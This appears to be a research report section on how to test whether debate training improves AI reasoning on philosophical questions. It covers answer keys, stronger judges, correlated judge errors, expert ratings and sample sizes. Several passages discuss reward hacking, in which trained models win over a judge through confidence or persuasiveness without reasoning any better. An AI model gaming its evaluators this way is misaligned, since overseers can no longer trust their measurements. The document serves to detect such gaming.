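Law also has an answer key because lawyers agree on many answers, unlike the philosophical questions that matter here. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists three conditions for training on a substitute task. Success on the substitute must reliably indicate success on the real task, this must remain true when the model is in use, and the skill must transfer to the real task. Researchers can use a hidden answer key to test all three conditions for law, but not to test whether the judge's approval still goes with good reasoning on philosophical questions about knowledge.

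Some parts of philosophy have answer keys. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to reason when someone can predict your choice or when dealing with a near copy of yourself. One specialist wrote most of them and another checked them all. Separate, unscored questions measure which decision theory a model favours. Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of the scored questions right, so a test of debate training would need a weaker debater.

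### Asking a stronger judge

Another approach, which Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post, is to train with small models and then score the answers with a more powerful judge that took no part in the training. This would work on questions without an answer key.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a test for models trained against a list of grading criteria, without debate. Every 20 training steps, the researchers score the model's answers to unfamiliar questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. They ignore the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because one judge may be more generous. They treat it as a warning sign when the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, because a fixed bias in either judge could not cause that.

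A bias that both judges share can still hide the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality $r$, bias $B$ and random noise $\epsilon$. Subtracting one judge's score from another's gives

$$J_1 - J_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

The difference between the two judges' scores cancels out true quality, but it also cancels out any bias the judges share. If training makes answers more confident but no better, and both judges favor confidence equally, both scores rise together and the rise can be mistaken for improvement.

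Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The dependence was even stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

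*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. This removes errors that at least one of them catches. The researchers call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth, and checked its members against human graders in medicine and science.

A stronger judge could also miss an improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they shared some of those models' mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones. If debate training produced a model better at philosophy than the judge, the judge might mark some of its best answers as wrong.

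There is direct evidence of bias in philosophy. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), language models proposed counterexamples to definitions of words such as "friend" and "game", then repaired the definitions. Five people, three of them philosophy graduate students, rated 60 of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. One counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the definition of "game" excluded. Opus counted it as a game, but four of the five people did not.

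The people often disagreed with one another too, so some of the difference reflects how hard the task is. But in 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, Opus accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. A critic trained with Opus as its judge would be rewarded for many objections that people reject.

### Having experts rate the arguments

Experts can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short texts on philosophy, AI safety and related subjects. They rated each critique on several criteria, including how central its target is and how successfully it attacks that target.

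One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques conclude that the argument fails, but only one gives a good reason. The bad critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters therefore gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The good critique's objection is that calling all her beliefs true, including her moral ones, is itself a moral claim. It scored between 0.95 and 1.

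Researchers could ask differently trained models the same philosophical questions and have experts rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Higher ratings for the debate-trained model would show that its arguments had improved by the standards of people who had time to examine them.

Some evidence suggests that experts can do this consistently. In a test on 52 critiques, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each one independently, then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, and three stayed large. The raters closely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views of its conclusion.

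Discussion can also spread mistakes. In panels of similar judges, Carro and colleagues found that minority members who started with the right general belief gave up their answers more often than those who started with the wrong belief switched to the correct one. Researchers should therefore keep the ratings from before the discussion, as Cooper and colleagues did.

Expert raters may recognise a debate-trained model's answers even when the source is hidden. Cooper and colleagues say that raters could often tell when a model had written a critique. Tone might give a debate-trained model away, as might a habit of answering objections in advance. To hide such signs, another model could rewrite all the answers in one style. Raters could then guess the source of each answer, and if they guessed better than chance, the blinding would have failed. Rewriting might also repair weak arguments, so the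 experts should rate some of the originals too.

The choice of experts also matters. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, so the ratings largely reflect one person's standards. A model that did well on the dataset might do worse when judged by philosophers from another tradition.

### Checks that do not depend on the verdict

Researchers can also check for faults that a reader can identify without deciding who is right, such as false quotations and invalid steps. They can reword a question and see whether the answer changes.

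Cooper and colleagues built a set of nearly 14,000 consistency tests of this kind and checked 567 of them by hand. For example, a model should not give "knowledge is justified true belief, and Smith knows" a higher probability than "knowledge is justified true belief" alone. If debate training reduced such contradictions, it would have made the model more reliable in at least one respect.

However, a model that gave each statement a probability of 50% would pass the test without evaluating either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models share an error and apply it consistently, there is no contradiction to detect.

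A more demanding test is whether the model finds objections that experts missed. Several experts would first list every objection they could think of to a philosophical text. Each model would then offer, say, three objections, and other experts would decide which were sound and new. Without a limit, a model could offer fifty and would probably find something new by luck. Success would be hard to explain as imitation of the experts who wrote the list, but the model might have read the objection elsewhere. Experts must also still judge whether the objection is sound.

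Researchers can also build a small answer key into an open-ended task. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has several copies of a model summarise the same document or write a story from the same material. One copy, the "spy", gets a version with important parts missing. The copies then read one another's work and vote on which of them is the spy. The program has a record of which copy is the spy, so it can reward correct votes. Writers lose reward when others suspect them.

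Wang and colleagues report win rates of 75.4% for summaries and 77.3% for creative writing with an 8-billion-parameter model. The training needed no outside judge, but someone or something still had to choose the winners of those comparisons. In a philosophy version of the game, the spy might get an account of the Gettier debate with the main replies removed. This training could teach a model to use the relevant arguments, but the other players would not suspect a well-informed player who held a mistaken view.

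### How many judgments would it take?

Even a well-designed test can be too small. Suppose a comparison model answers 60% of questions well and debate training would raise that to 64%. The number of independent judgments needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.60 and $p_2$ is 0.64. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The result is about 2,300.

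By comparison, at 60% accuracy, the 92 pairs in *TASTE* give a standard error of about 5 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 92}$), which is larger than the gain. Based on the published schedule, Baig and colleagues needed about 90 hours of researchers' time to produce them.

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose the debate-trained model alone answers 12% of the questions well, and the comparison model alone answers another 8% well. The gain is still 4 points, but about 980 questions are enough to detect it.

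Mistakes by the graders make the gain harder to see. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates, the share of good answers that it accepts ($q_1$) and the share of bad answers that it rejects ($q_0$). If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, the measured share is

$$m = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With both rates at 80%, a true 60% appears as 56% and a true 64% as 58.4%. The 4-point gain shrinks to 2.4 points, and detecting it takes about 6,700 judgments per model instead of 2,300.

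This assumes that the grader is equally accurate for both models. Suppose instead that debate training leaves the true share at 60% but makes bad answers more persuasive, so that the grader rejects only 70% of them. The measured share rises from 56% to 60%, a false gain of 4 points. A larger sample would make the researchers more confident in this gain without correcting the error.

Researchers can use a smaller set of trusted labels to estimate the two error rates and correct for them. They should do this separately for each training method, because the methods may produce different kinds of mistakes. For open philosophical questions, the trusted labels would have to come from experts, so the corrected figure would estimate how often those experts would approve the answers.

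### One design that combines the checks

Researchers have begun to study parts of this problem. *The Counterexample Game* tests self-play on philosophical definitions but does not train the models, and *From RLVR to RLSVR* trains models on open-ended writing without a debate judge. Kenton et al. and Arcadia Alignment both say they plan to extend their debate work to tasks that are harder to verify.

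A fuller test could first train a judge on debates about stories, mathematics and programming, then freeze it. Copies of one model would then train on the same mixture of open philosophical questions and decision-theory questions whose answer key stays hidden. The copies would differ only in whether they train by debate with a rebuttal, by consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer, or with the judge alone.

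Debate, consultancy and the judge alone would each get the same total computation, including what the critic and the judge use. Consultancy and the judge alone need less, so they could use the remainder for more attempts or longer reasoning. Each method should run at least three times, because runs of the same method can differ by chance.

After training, each model would answer new questions by itself, with the same limits on length and thinking time. About 1,000 decision-theory questions would be enough to detect a 4-point gain under the assumptions above. Even if all 407 existing questions were kept out of training, a test using them could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

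Three experts would also compare answers to 200 open questions. Each answer would set out the best considerations on both sides and say how much they matter, so the experts could judge it without having to agree with its conclusion. Before reading, the experts would record their own views, as the human judges did in the study by Carro and colleagues. The researchers could then check whether the experts preferred answers that matched those views.

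Two hundred comparisons give about an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for one method over another. Each expert would need 50 to 150 hours to rate one answer from each method, assuming 5 to 15 minutes per answer, the time Cooper and colleagues needed for short critiques.

Meanwhile, a stronger judge from another company would score versions of each model from throughout training, and programs would count false quotations and contradictions. These results could reveal a problem but would not count as evidence of transfer by themselves. The researchers would publish a table like this before training began:

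| Result | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Debate beats both other methods by about 4 points or more on the hidden key, and experts prefer its answers about 60% of the time | For transfer, including to open questions |
| Debate beats both on the hidden key, but experts show no preference | For transfer to questions with definite answers only |
| Experts prefer debate's answers, but accuracy on the hidden key does not improve | Undecided, because the experts may be responding to style |
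| The frozen judge approves more answers, but neither accuracy nor expert ratings improve | Against transfer of reasoning; persuasion has probably carried over |
| All three methods improve equally | Against any special benefit from the critic |

The researchers should also define "does not improve." If the measured gain from debate were zero on 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +3 points, which would rule out a gain of 4. With 92 questions, the interval would run from about −9 to +9, too wide to rule out that gain, so the researchers should record the result as undecided.
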